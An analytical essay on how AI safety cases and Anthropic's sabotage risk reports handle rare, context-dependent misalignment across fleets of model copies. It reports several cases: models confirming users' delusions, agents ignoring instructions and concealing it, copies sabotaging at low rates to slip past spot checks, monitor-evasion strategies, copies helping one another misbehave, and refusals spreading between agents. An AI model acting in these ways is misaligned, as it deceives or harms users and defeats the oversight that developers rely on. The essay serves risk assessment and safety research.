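|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several of these signs, so the rows overlap. The message share for suicide includes implicit signs, while the user share counts only explicit ones. ChatGPT has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users. If the shares haven't changed, the first row would now represent 840,000 people, but OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially.

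People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some mention them in conversation. These signs of distress are not in themselves failures of the model, but the model fails if it responds badly, for instance by agreeing with a frightened user that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts.

Even the count of distressed users is uncertain, because a detector for something this rare can easily produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose 0.03% of users had signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.04% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and more than half of them would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

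OpenAI reports the quality of the model's responses separately. In an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* repeats that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The remaining 8% therefore can't be applied to 560,000 people to estimate how many of them ChatGPT fails each week.

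OpenAI gives only a relative improvement for real traffic, an estimated 65% fewer substandard responses in difficult mental health conversations. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 560,000 people received one relevant response, a 3.5% rate would leave about 19,600 substandard responses a week and a 0.35% rate about 1,960. The clinicians who rated responses also disagreed about which were substandard, agreeing with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

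Anthropic has published figures that come closer to measuring how a model affects its users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own moral judgements, or take over personal decisions. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Disempowerment patterns*, says that Claude's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

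Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of Claude conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one group of these, users believed that intelligence agencies or relatives were persecuting them, and Claude told them the evidence had "CONFIRMED" it. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this potential. The 100 million is an assumption, and the rate comes from Claude, so the total for another company's model could be very different.

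A conversation with this potential does no harm if the user ignores the answer, so the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, or about 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day at the same scale. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and few people come back to tell a chatbot they regret taking its advice.

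The classifiers were also imprecise. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a classifier could confuse "moderate" with "severe" every time and still meet that standard. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Most groups of conversations with potential to distort reality also became worse as they went on, with the user building on each confirmation. Confirming one person's delusion 50 times probably does more harm than giving 50 people one careless confirmation each. So even harms that build up gradually may not be proportional to the number of bad responses.

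### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Christiano defines a setting as low-stakes if the harm an AI can do before its developer retrains it is small compared with everything at stake. *Low stakes alignment* divides the alignment problem roughly into this setting and "handling catastrophes", which the notes *Low vs high stakes alignment* call the high-stakes setting. A developer can notice errors and correct the model before they accumulate in the low-stakes setting, but one error may be irreversible in the high-stakes setting.

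Suppose one fleet is on course to make a million errors that cost $1 each, while another has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a single error that costs $1 billion. Both have an expected loss of $1 million. If the first fleet's developer notices the problem after 10,000 errors and fixes it, the loss is only $10,000. The second fleet's developer sees no sign of the problem in the fleet's record until the error has already cost $1 billion.

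Christiano makes the advantage of low stakes precise with a bound from online learning, the theory of systems that continue to learn as they work. The goal is for the AI's total shortfall over T steps, compared with a fully aligned AI, to be at most about

ρ × k × √T,

where ρ is the most harm that one step can do and k is the number of steps before the developer can retrain on the results. Treat a day of a fleet's activity as one step, and suppose that a day's errors can cost at most $1 million and that the developer retrains every day. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is $10 million after 100 days and $100 million after 10,000 days. The average loss per day falls from $100,000 to $10,000, even if users bring new kinds of task, because the model keeps learning from the tasks they actually bring. If a single day's errors could cost a trillion dollars, however, the bound would permit the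 entire loss on the first day.

The argument assumes that AIs can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people, and that the developer can recognise a good decision. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for simpler learning problems, but Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

The Claude study casts doubt on whether developers can recognise good decisions well enough. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, even where they seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. Retraining on those ratings could make the problem worse. On 360 invented prompts, a model that scores answers for training neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such responses. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes the general problem that trial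 and error cannot correct faults hidden from the people making the corrections.

When the stakes are high, an error may do serious harm even if it is obvious and quickly corrected. In August 2012, a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders to the stock market. The firm fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, according to a comment on the essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, but that was long enough to put it out of business.

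The essay argues that fixing problems as they appear does little about the worst ones. Its example is an insurer that finds a way to prevent each kind of fire after it happens. The essay assumes that losses have no upper limit and that their expected value is infinite, and several readers object that real insurers cap their liabilities. But the argument also works with finite losses. Suppose an insurer pays for a $5 million fire every year, a $100 million fire every ten years and a $5 billion fire every century. Preventing the first two kinds would eliminate 99% of fires but only 23% of the average annual cost. It would also remove many of the warnings that fires can be serious.

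A developer who fixes every fault that users report is in a similar position if the most dangerous faults have different causes from the reported ones. The average failure rate will fall, perhaps by a factor of 100, but the chance of a catastrophe will hardly change.

Testing in advance is also difficult. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully escape human control "dangerous inputs". A developer can give the file-tidying assistant a folder of worthless files and see what it deletes, but cannot safely give an AI a real chance to seize power to see whether it takes it. The AI has to behave well the first time it meets a dangerous input, based on what it learned from safe ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in controlling an AI's motives. The AI's average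 behaviour on safe inputs is relevant evidence only if the developer can show that good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones.

### The dispute over mostly aligned models

If a model behaves well on nearly every input, the remaining few could still matter a great deal. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) records a discussion of this problem that Rohan Subramani began on the Slack workspace of Constellation, an AI safety research centre. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Rose commented on three claims by Subramani:

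1. On the vast majority of inputs they meet in practice, today's AIs try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and users intend. He gives this a probability of about 90%.
2. This is on track to remain true up to early superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people. He gives this about 80% if the first claim is true.
3. Even if people only ever build AIs like this, misalignment is more than 10% likely to cause an existential catastrophe, because of what the AIs do on the tiny minority of other inputs. He believes this, but sees a 20% chance that he will change his mind within six months.

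Together, the first two numbers give a 72% chance that AIs are mostly aligned now and on track to remain so.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published earlier in 2026, gives reasons to doubt the first claim. It reports that AIs sometimes do very unintended things to succeed at difficult tasks. Its author often runs agents for long periods on large, hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming under close supervision. Subramani could therefore be right about most inputs but wrong about an important minority. That minority may grow as people give agents longer and harder tasks.

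Subramani also asked whether more of the existential risk comes from AIs whose large-scale goals constantly conflict with what people intended (coherent misalignment) or from AIs that adopt such goals only on rare occasions (context-dependent misalignment). Someone could accept all three claims and still choose coherent misalignment. For example, suppose the risk is 12% if AIs remain mostly aligned and 50% if they do not. Using Subramani's 72% probability that AIs remain mostly aligned, mostly aligned AIs would contribute 8.6 percentage points of risk and the others 14.

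Cotton-Barratt disagrees with the third claim and thinks consistently misaligned AIs account for most of the risk. But he also thinks rare misalignment makes a world with consistently misaligned AIs significantly more likely. He suggests the question may be whether it more than doubles the chance of such a world. He thinks it doesn't, but he isn't confident.

If rare misalignment multiplies the chance of a bad outcome by m, the share of the risk that would disappear without it is (m − 1)/m. That share is a third if m is 1.5, half if m is 2 and two-thirds if m is 3. Doubling is the natural dividing line because, above it, more than half of the risk would disappear without rare misalignment. The same catastrophe can therefore be attributed to either rare or consistent misalignment. For example, a consistently misaligned AI might cause it directly, but only because a rarely misaligned one had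 helped to create that AI.

Kokotajlo asked whether the first claim would be true of human slaves. An enslaved person might almost always obey an owner while wanting to be free the whole time. Likewise, an AI with a constant hidden goal could behave well on almost every input, so counting its bad actions would make it look rarely misaligned. To tell it apart from an AI that adopts a bad goal only in odd contexts, a developer would need evidence about why it behaves well the rest of the time.

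However, a constant unintended goal may not be dangerous in itself. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. On that view, how an AI behaves on dangerous inputs matters more than how often the unintended goal is present.

### Acting alone, recruiting others or shaping a successor

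Much of the disagreement is about what one misaligned copy could do before it stops or somebody stops it. It might cause a catastrophe by itself, it might need help from other copies, or the danger might come only from a later model that is consistently misaligned.

The risk from a copy acting alone depends on how often dangerous goals appear in sessions where the copy could act on them. Suppose a fleet runs 100 billion sessions a year, and one session in ten million gives a copy an opportunity to cause a catastrophe. That makes 10,000 opportunities a year. If dangerous goals appear in one session in ten million, whether or not there is an opportunity, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 a year. If dangerous goals are 1,000 times as common in sessions with an opportunity, perhaps because those are the longest and most ambitious tasks, the expected number is one a year. In both cases,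 dangerous goals would appear in about 10,000 sessions a year, so the average over all sessions would be almost the same.

An accident is much less likely to do that much damage than a deliberate attempt. In the comments on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, one commenter argues that an existential catastrophe is very hard to cause by mistake, so the AI would have to be trying to cause one. The commenter adds that an AI capable enough to succeed would also generalise well, so it might handle unusual situations well. But its skills might generalise better than its motives, which the commenter considers plausible. To do that much damage, a lone copy would also have to keep its goal through many steps, as in the earlier example of a theft that takes five bad actions.

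Subramani's side would gain support if tests found that dangerous goals were much more common in tasks with extensive access than in ordinary ones, and lasted for whole sessions. It would lose support if the rate was equally low at every level of access, or if developers could show that no single session had enough access to do irreversible harm.

A copy too weak to do much harm alone could try to recruit others through shared notes, code or servers. A useful experiment would place a copy with a known dangerous goal in a simulated fleet and count how many others helped it, ignored it or reported it. If most helped, one copy's dangerous goal could become a fleet-wide problem within hours. A larger fleet might even be safer if the copies reliably refused and alerted people, because more of them could report the problem. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that copies help one another misbehave,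 and the investigators found none that tried to alert anyone. But those agents were trying to pass a test, and they might respond differently to a request for help in seizing power.

A copy that could neither act alone nor recruit others might still influence its successors. If developers use AI agents to prepare training data or write training code, a single act of sabotage could affect every copy of the next model. This is one way rare misalignment could act as Cotton-Barratt's multiplier. Developers could estimate the multiplier by planting harmless sabotage in their own training projects and measuring how often reviewers missed it and how much it changed the resulting model. If reviewers caught nearly all of it, or later training removed the changes, the multiplier for this route would probably be close to 1.

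Later models could also become consistently misaligned without earlier ones contributing to it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current models as pretty well aligned but expresses serious worry about future ones. If developers nearly eliminated rare misbehaviour and the next generation still had consistent dangerous goals, that would be strong evidence for Cotton-Barratt's view. If consistent goals appeared only in models that misaligned copies had helped to train, the evidence would favour Subramani's.

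## How published safety cases and risk reports treat differences between copies

Anthropic's risk reports rely heavily on the distinction between coherent and context-dependent misalignment. Earlier safety case templates treated large deployments more simply.

### The early templates

In the method of Clymer and colleagues (2024), a developer divides the deployment into subsystems, assesses the risk from each, and then asks what could go wrong when they interact. This avoids averaging over the whole deployment, but the developer still averages within each subsystem. If all file-tidying assistants form one subsystem, its low average risk will hide the higher risk for users with mirrored folders. The developer could put those users in a separate subsystem only after learning that mirrored folders affect the risk.

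A template for cyber inability arguments, also from 2024, relies on a model's performance on tasks that stand in for parts of a cyberattack. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the model succeeds at each 10% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about once in 100,000 tries. The model looks incapable at that rate, but a fleet that made a million attempts would complete about ten attacks. An attacker who could check each step and repeat it until it worked would need only about 50 tries at individual steps, on average. Anyone arguing from task scores therefore has to specify how many attempts the deployment allows and whether an attacker can retry a failed step.

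The guarantee in the 2025 safety case sketch based on debate is explicitly about the AI's average error. The sketch excludes deployments in which a few errors could be catastrophic, which makes using an average easier to defend, although unusually bad runs remain a problem.

### The 2025 pilot report

Anthropic published its first report on misalignment risk in October 2025. As Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, it was practice for reports that the company might later have to write under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. The subject is "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) makes three main claims about Claude Opus 4:

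- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across interactions.

The last claim includes the caveat that the model "may still take clearly-misaligned actions in rare isolated contexts", so the pilot does not assume that every copy behaves like the average one. It relies on the idea that one bad copy could do little harm, because most routes to catastrophe require long, reliable and hidden work. Anthropic concedes that its evidence is less reassuring about harm from one-off actions.

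One of the pilot's tests is whether a model can commit an obvious act of sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks, but often enough that at least one copy probably does it during the deployment. The copies cannot consult each other, so each would have to act at random with the right probability. For example, if each copy commits sabotage with probability one in 100,000 and inspectors check 1% of a million sessions, the fleet will produce about ten acts, and the inspectors will have only about a 10% chance of seeing one. Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real deployment, though it was somewhat competent when it could foresee an obvious difference between monitored and unmonitored sessions.

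Anthropic ran a related test on later models, asking them to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. In realistic conditions, with no hint about how to randomise, the models' rates fell to zero. This is useful evidence against the possibility that a model deliberately keeps its misbehaviour rare. It is barely relevant to context-dependent misalignment, where the misbehaviour is rare because the context that triggers it is rare, and no copy has to calculate a rate.

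### How Anthropic defines the two kinds of misalignment

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 defined two kinds of misalignment. A model with dangerous coherent misaligned goals would be motivated by them across a wide range of ordinary interactions, and would act flexibly to pursue and conceal them. A model with dangerous context-dependent misalignment would take on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of interactions, but would not pursue or hide it elsewhere.

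Anthropic argues that dangerous context-dependent misalignment is not common in Opus 4.6, if it exists at all. The company calls this argument "somewhat weaker" than its argument against coherent goals, because it depends more on which scenarios the company tested. Anthropic relies on safeguards to manage the remaining risk.

Part of the evidence is experience with earlier models. Many people had used them, sometimes for high-stakes work, and Anthropic would have expected warning signs if any had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic adds in parentheses that those models probably also lacked goals that appear only occasionally. The argument is much weaker for these goals, because one that affected most sessions would leave traces in millions of them, while one that appeared in a few sessions a month might leave nothing that anybody recognised.

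Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, applies much of this reasoning to the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally. It separately assesses Claude Gov, a variant of Sonnet 4.5, and a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses less often. A safety case for one set of weights would not automatically cover either model.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the fullest definitions of coherent and context-dependent misalignment. It describes a coherently misaligned assistant as a single, broadly consistent agent, and a context-dependent one as many "sub-agents" that different inputs activate, at least one of which is misaligned. Real models could fall anywhere between these extremes. As a rough measure of coherence, Anthropic suggests the fraction of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computation, though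 researchers would need to see everything happening inside the model to calculate it.

That fraction differs from the share of deployed copies that are misaligned. A trigger that makes up a tiny part of all possible text might still appear in a document that half the fleet reads every morning, while one that covers a large part might never come up in use. To estimate fleet risk, a developer would have to weight each input by how often copies receive it and how much harm they could do when they do.

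Anthropic gives several reasons to think coherent misalignment is more dangerous than incoherent misalignment. A goal present in more contexts is more likely to be there when a good opportunity for harm arises. Copies that share a goal can also combine small actions, with one preparing the way for another. Coherent misalignment is more likely to have appeared during training, and if it survived, it was under more pressure to become hidden. Finally, if only a few copies are misaligned at any time, the others can supervise them, provided that the copies fail independently.

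However, Anthropic acknowledges that situations that look like good opportunities to do harm may also be the ones that trigger misalignment. It expects this overlap to be "rare, but possible". The argument about rare contexts depends mainly on how often the overlap occurs, because that determines the expected harm, and Anthropic gives no estimate of it.

### Better behaviour on average, but more risk

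A model's average behavior can improve while the total risk increases. Anthropic says Mythos Preview was its best-aligned released model by a significant margin, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compares it to a skilled mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous climbs.

If a new model fails half as often per action but takes ten times as many actions with access to sensitive systems, the expected number of failures with that access rises fivefold, even though a comparison of failure rates alone would show only an improvement.

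According to the April report, the model occasionally ignored instructions to get round technical obstacles. Anthropic's automated pipeline found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions (single stretches of model output), which is fewer than two in a million. But if only one completion in 1,000 involved an obstacle of the relevant kind, the rate in those situations could be up to 0.2%. The severe incidents all involved earlier versions of the model, before some of the most effective training changes. Anthropic found no sign that a hidden goal caused the behaviour.

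### The evidence about rare contexts

Audits look for bad behaviour in invented scenarios. Anthropic considers them better at finding coherent misalignment than the narrow, context-dependent kind, because a model with a narrow trigger may behave well on nearly every input an auditor tries. To find misalignment that appears only in rare contexts, Anthropic relies more on monitoring its own staff's use of the model.

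This matches deployment better than most pre-release tests could. The April report considers only risks from use inside the company, and staff had already used Mythos Preview there for real work, which the model couldn't dismiss as a test. Anthropic believes this work probably included opportunities relevant to all six routes to harm that the report examines. It accepts that internal use may be less varied than an audit and that behaviour could change if employees began using the model through new software.

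In one exercise, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several contexts with the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit did not detect this behavior. A clean start removes this kind of difference between copies, because the model was safe until it had built up enough history.

Anthropic points out that none of its employees were using models in a way that would trigger this behaviour, and that its monitors detected the behaviour when it occurred. The audits had also succeeded in all three earlier exercises. But a developer can't dismiss the latest audit's failure as unrealistic, because Anthropic considers the triggering conditions plausible in real use and agents with memory files are becoming more common.

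Anthropic concludes from this with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, but it does not rule out tendencies that the assessment failed to elicit. In a separate piece, Redwood Research examines the claim that the assessment would probably have caught coherent misalignment. It also suggests that such assessments are not yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, the low risk rating depends more on the model's limited abilities than on knowledge of how every copy behaves, and it will need new support as models become more capable.

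### The assumption that a bad model tries more than once

Anthropic's monitors mostly read records of what copies have already done, so they cannot prevent the first harmful act. They may still catch it in time to reverse the damage or prevent the next one. The argument therefore depends on the model attempting harm more than once.

Anthropic supports this with a calculation in a footnote. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p is 1/n, and the chance of any other number is then

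1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1).

Even if a model chose the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely, it would have a 56% chance of attacking either never or at least twice when given three opportunities. That chance approaches 63% as the number of opportunities grows.

The calculation does not show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again, because the 63% includes a 37% chance of no attack at all. With many opportunities and an average of one attack, the chance of a second attack, given a first, is 42%. This chance is lower for rarer misbehaviour. If the expected number of attacks over the whole deployment is 0.1, there is exactly one attack in 95% of the cases where there is any.

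The argument still partly holds if the rate is uncertain. Suppose the expected number of attacks is equally likely to be 0.1 or 100. Seeing one attack would be strong evidence for 100, and the chance that there was at least one more would be about 92%. The conclusion depends on how likely very low rates are compared with high ones, and nobody knows this for context-dependent misalignment.

Anthropic's assumption that decisions to attack are "roughly independent" for the most common risks is also doubtful. Copies that share a trigger would tend to attack together. This makes repeated attempts more likely, but the monitoring might miss all of them because of the same gap.

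### What the monitors cover

Anthropic is unusually open about the substantial gaps in its monitoring. In April, one monitor checked all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software. A second monitor checked both prompts and output, but only for a quarter of the relevant exchanges from that software and 0.2% of other traffic involving tools. It still covered part of most long sessions, because they contain many exchanges. After further filtering, researchers read about 50 records a week.

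A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system. The improved monitor could largely resist 7.5 of ten attack strategies (half marks were possible), but it caught almost none of the attacks using the best one. An average over strategies would hide this. If a copy discovered the best strategy and passed it on, the detection rate for the whole fleet could fall from high to nearly zero. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find that strategy without help.

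Bad behaviour can also be harder to catch in long transcripts. On one difficult set of tests, the improved monitor caught 87% of bad transcripts. This fell to 63% when researchers put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before the bad behaviour, and to 32% when they also put 200,000 after it. The last condition is less like real use, where the monitor reads a session several times as it unfolds. On another set, the monitor still caught 87% after 400,000 harmless tokens. Even so, the copies with the longest histories may be the hardest to monitor, and they may also differ most from the copies in ordinary tests.

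Another weakness of the monitor that reads prompts, as a check on rare contexts, is that it sees much of the text the monitored copy saw. A passage that triggers bad behaviour in the copy might also mislead the monitor. The monitor that reads only output is less exposed to this risk. In April both monitors ran on Opus 4.6, an older model than the one they were checking, so they differed somewhat from that model but were not fully independent of it.

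### Spread between copies

In the April report, Anthropic also considers whether a copy could pass on a complex plan, or the unusual text that made it misaligned, to other copies. Copies inside the company communicate mainly through code, messages and other text that people or monitors can read. Anthropic argues that somebody would probably come across such information if it reached hundreds of copies over a few days. A failed first attempt to spread it might also attract attention. Anthropic considers spread through the open internet unlikely, partly because few people outside the company could use Mythos Preview.

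Anthropic limits this argument to attacks that take days and to damage that people can undo. Those limits look important after the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents began to cooperate through plain text within about a day, and Anthropic's own staff took three days to notice the refusals that had spread through a shared notebook. The point about few outside users would not apply to a widely released model.

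Mallen, of Redwood Research, calls the April analysis largely good and agrees that the risk was low for that model, but he objects that the analysis does not affect the rest of the report. The later sections on overall risk do not refer to it, and they assume the model's motives at the start of deployment are representative of its motives throughout. He doubts that Anthropic could defend this approach for long, because its main reason for not worrying is that Mythos Preview is bad at long, stealthy plans, and models are improving at those.

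He credits only the April report with discussing this kind of spread, but both of Anthropic's February reports already had a section under the same heading. thezvi lists eight routes to harm from the August report, and none is the spread of misalignment between copies, although Mallen had proposed adding it. The closest is a persistent unauthorised deployment inside the company, but misalignment can spread without one, as it did in the notebook case.

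### The August 2026 report

In August, Anthropic redefined misalignment as a property of "a specific computation" that a model carries out in a particular context (quoted by thezvi). One copy can therefore be misaligned while another with the same weights is not, and a copy can become misaligned partway through a session. This definition fits a fleet whose copies behave differently much better than one that treats alignment as a property of the whole model.

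The new definitions also separate the coherence of misalignment from its breadth, which the April report combined. Misaligned behaviour is coherent if it serves a consistent goal. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears over a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough that training and evaluation could plausibly miss it. So a model could have a coherent misaligned goal that appears only in one rare context.

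thezvi objects that the context could be "you are confident you are not in training". Such misalignment would be context-dependent by this definition, because no test would find it, but it might affect most of the deployment. Suppose a dangerous goal appears whenever a copy has access to real company servers. It could show up in none of the tests and in 30% of internal sessions. Calling it "context-dependent" would suggest something rare when only the tests had made it look rare.

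Anthropic defines the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm from all misaligned computations that its safeguards fail to prevent. In principle, this handles differences between copies correctly, because expected harms add up even if copies are unequal or fail together. The company divides the risk from its listed routes to harm into three parts: known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. Each part is the product of

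probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm not mitigated.

The formula is hard to fill in because it requires the share of harm a monitor prevents, while tests measure the share of bad transcripts it catches. Suppose 99 failures would each do one unit of harm and one would do 1,000. Monitors that stopped the 99 small failures but missed the large one would stop 99% of failures but only 9% of the harm.

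Anthropic considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It also judges the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment to be low, but with less confidence. thezvi agrees that this is probably true but finds the arguments weak, describing them as mostly an appeal to experience. He also doubts the argument that a model would have to reveal itself at least once before it succeeded, because Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour, and a dangerous attempt might not stand out from it.

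In the August monitoring figures reported by thezvi, the second stage of filtering reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the real cases. If the filter always discards the same kind of case, its misses are not independent, and even a model that misbehaves often could escape notice.

### How the rating changed and who reviewed it

Anthropic expresses its conclusions in words, not probabilities. In the pilot, Anthropic explained that it did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise estimate. Readers therefore cannot check the ratings against a numerical limit like Clymer and colleagues' 0.1%.

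| Date | Rating of misalignment or sabotage risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

The boundary between "low" and "very low" is not sharp. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) first wrote "low" in the summary, then corrected it to "very low" to match the main text. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August change as a rise in Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic harm. In a later system card, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

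Anthropic changed the rating because of incidents, not because of a new measurement of rare contexts. thezvi notes that Anthropic still thought its detailed arguments probably supported "very low", but chose "low" out of caution. This was reasonable, since the incidents were evidence that the arguments might be incomplete. It also shows that the rating depends only loosely on the formula.

The August rating covers Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. A model that is never released to the public can therefore have many copies running, and those copies can have more access to sensitive systems than most public ones.

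METR reviewed the pilot and two versions of the Opus 4.6 report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February 11 version, finds the evidence generally clear but identifies places where more analysis would help. METR gave the same verdict on the evidence in the version it received on March 3. Anthropic let METR read the passages removed from the public text, which matters because outsiders cannot judge a monitor whose weaknesses are secret. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in the general February report. thezvi reports that the trust with the power to request an outside review of the August report had not done so.

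The documents differ in what they analyse and in how much they say about rare contexts and links between copies:

| Document | Unit of analysis | Rare contexts | Dependence and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | Subsystems of a deployment | Warning about inputs too rare for tests | Assessment of interactions between subsystems |
| Debate sketch, 2025 | A run of an AI research agent | Excludes settings where a few errors are catastrophic | Resets the system after each run |
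| Anthropic, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Caveat about rare, isolated actions | No separate section on spread |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Admits a weaker case than for coherent goals | Section on limits to spread |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, possibly made up of sub-agents | Relies on internal use and monitoring | Assumes roughly independent attacks; argues that people would notice spread |
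| August 2026 report, as described by thezvi | A computation in a context | Separate term, judged low with less confidence | No separate route to harm for spread |

### Other companies' documents

Mallen also checked what other developers had published by May 2026. According to Redwood Research, neither Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 nor xAI's for Grok 4.1 contains a substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model. Google DeepMind does discuss a related concern, "goal drift", in a general paper on its approach to safety.

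OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also lacks such an analysis, but it has much more relevant evidence, including evidence about monitoring. Readers have to do the averaging step themselves to work out what that evidence implies for a whole fleet. Meta's safety report on Muse Spark is better because it combines its evidence into an overall assessment of loss of control, but it doesn't mention that misalignment could spread between copies after release.

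## How a safety case can account for differences between copies

A developer can replace the averaging step with a longer argument that deals with the differences between copies one at a time:

1. State a claim about the whole fleet over a stated period.
2. Divide the contexts that copies will meet into groups.
3. Bound or forecast the failure rate in each group.
4. Add an allowance for contexts that nobody listed.
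5. Argue separately about shared causes and spread between copies.
6. State how much harm a failure can do in each group.
7. Name the observations that would make the developer withdraw the claim.

### The claim and the groups of contexts

A failure rate doesn't account for the number of copies, so the claim should cover the fleet's total effect. For example, a developer might claim with 95% confidence that a billion sessions of one version of a model over the next year will cause less than $1 million of expected damage. The developer has to make the argument again if it changes the model or if use doubles.

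Suppose the billion sessions consist of ordinary use (99%), long autonomous tasks (0.99%) and tasks with conflicting or impossible demands ("conflicted tasks", 0.01%). Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, which is a good reason to separate conflicted tasks from the rest.

Grouping helps most when failure rates differ widely between groups and little within them. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method of this kind for machine-learning systems such as those in driverless cars. The method estimates a separate failure probability for each situation and updates it as evidence arrives. Within each group, the tests still have to include different cases in the same proportions as real use. To know how large each group is, the developer also needs software that can assign real sessions to groups.

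### Dividing 300,000 tests among the groups

Suppose the developer can run 300,000 tests and the model passes them all. The table shows the rule-of-three bound for each group, first with tests divided in proportion to use and then with the same number for each group.

| Group | Sessions a year | Tests in proportion to use | Failures a year, at most | Equal tests | Failures a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
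| Ordinary use | 990 million | 297,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Long tasks | 9.9 million | 2,970 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 300 |
| Conflicted tasks | 100,000 | 30 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 3 |

If the developer allocates tests in proportion to use, the fleet as a whole should have at most about 10,000 failures, but all of them could be in one group. Only 30 tests cover conflicted tasks, so the model could fail on a tenth of those tasks without the developer seeing a failure in testing.

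Testing conflicted tasks and ordinary use equally reduces the bound for conflicted tasks from 10,000 failures to three, but raises the bounds for ordinary use and for the whole fleet to about 30,000. A developer who cares only about the number of failures should therefore test in proportion to use. Equal testing is better if failures on conflicted tasks do much more harm than failures in ordinary use.

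Testing alone still cannot meet a strict target. The 100,000 tests of conflicted tasks match the number the fleet will meet in a year, so even if none fails, the rule of three allows for up to three failures that year. If one such failure could be catastrophic and the safety case allowed a 0.1% chance of one in a year, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, which is as many conflicted tasks as the fleet would meet in 3,000 years. A forecast from the riskiest inputs might give a lower figure than the rule of three, but it would not guarantee that figure.

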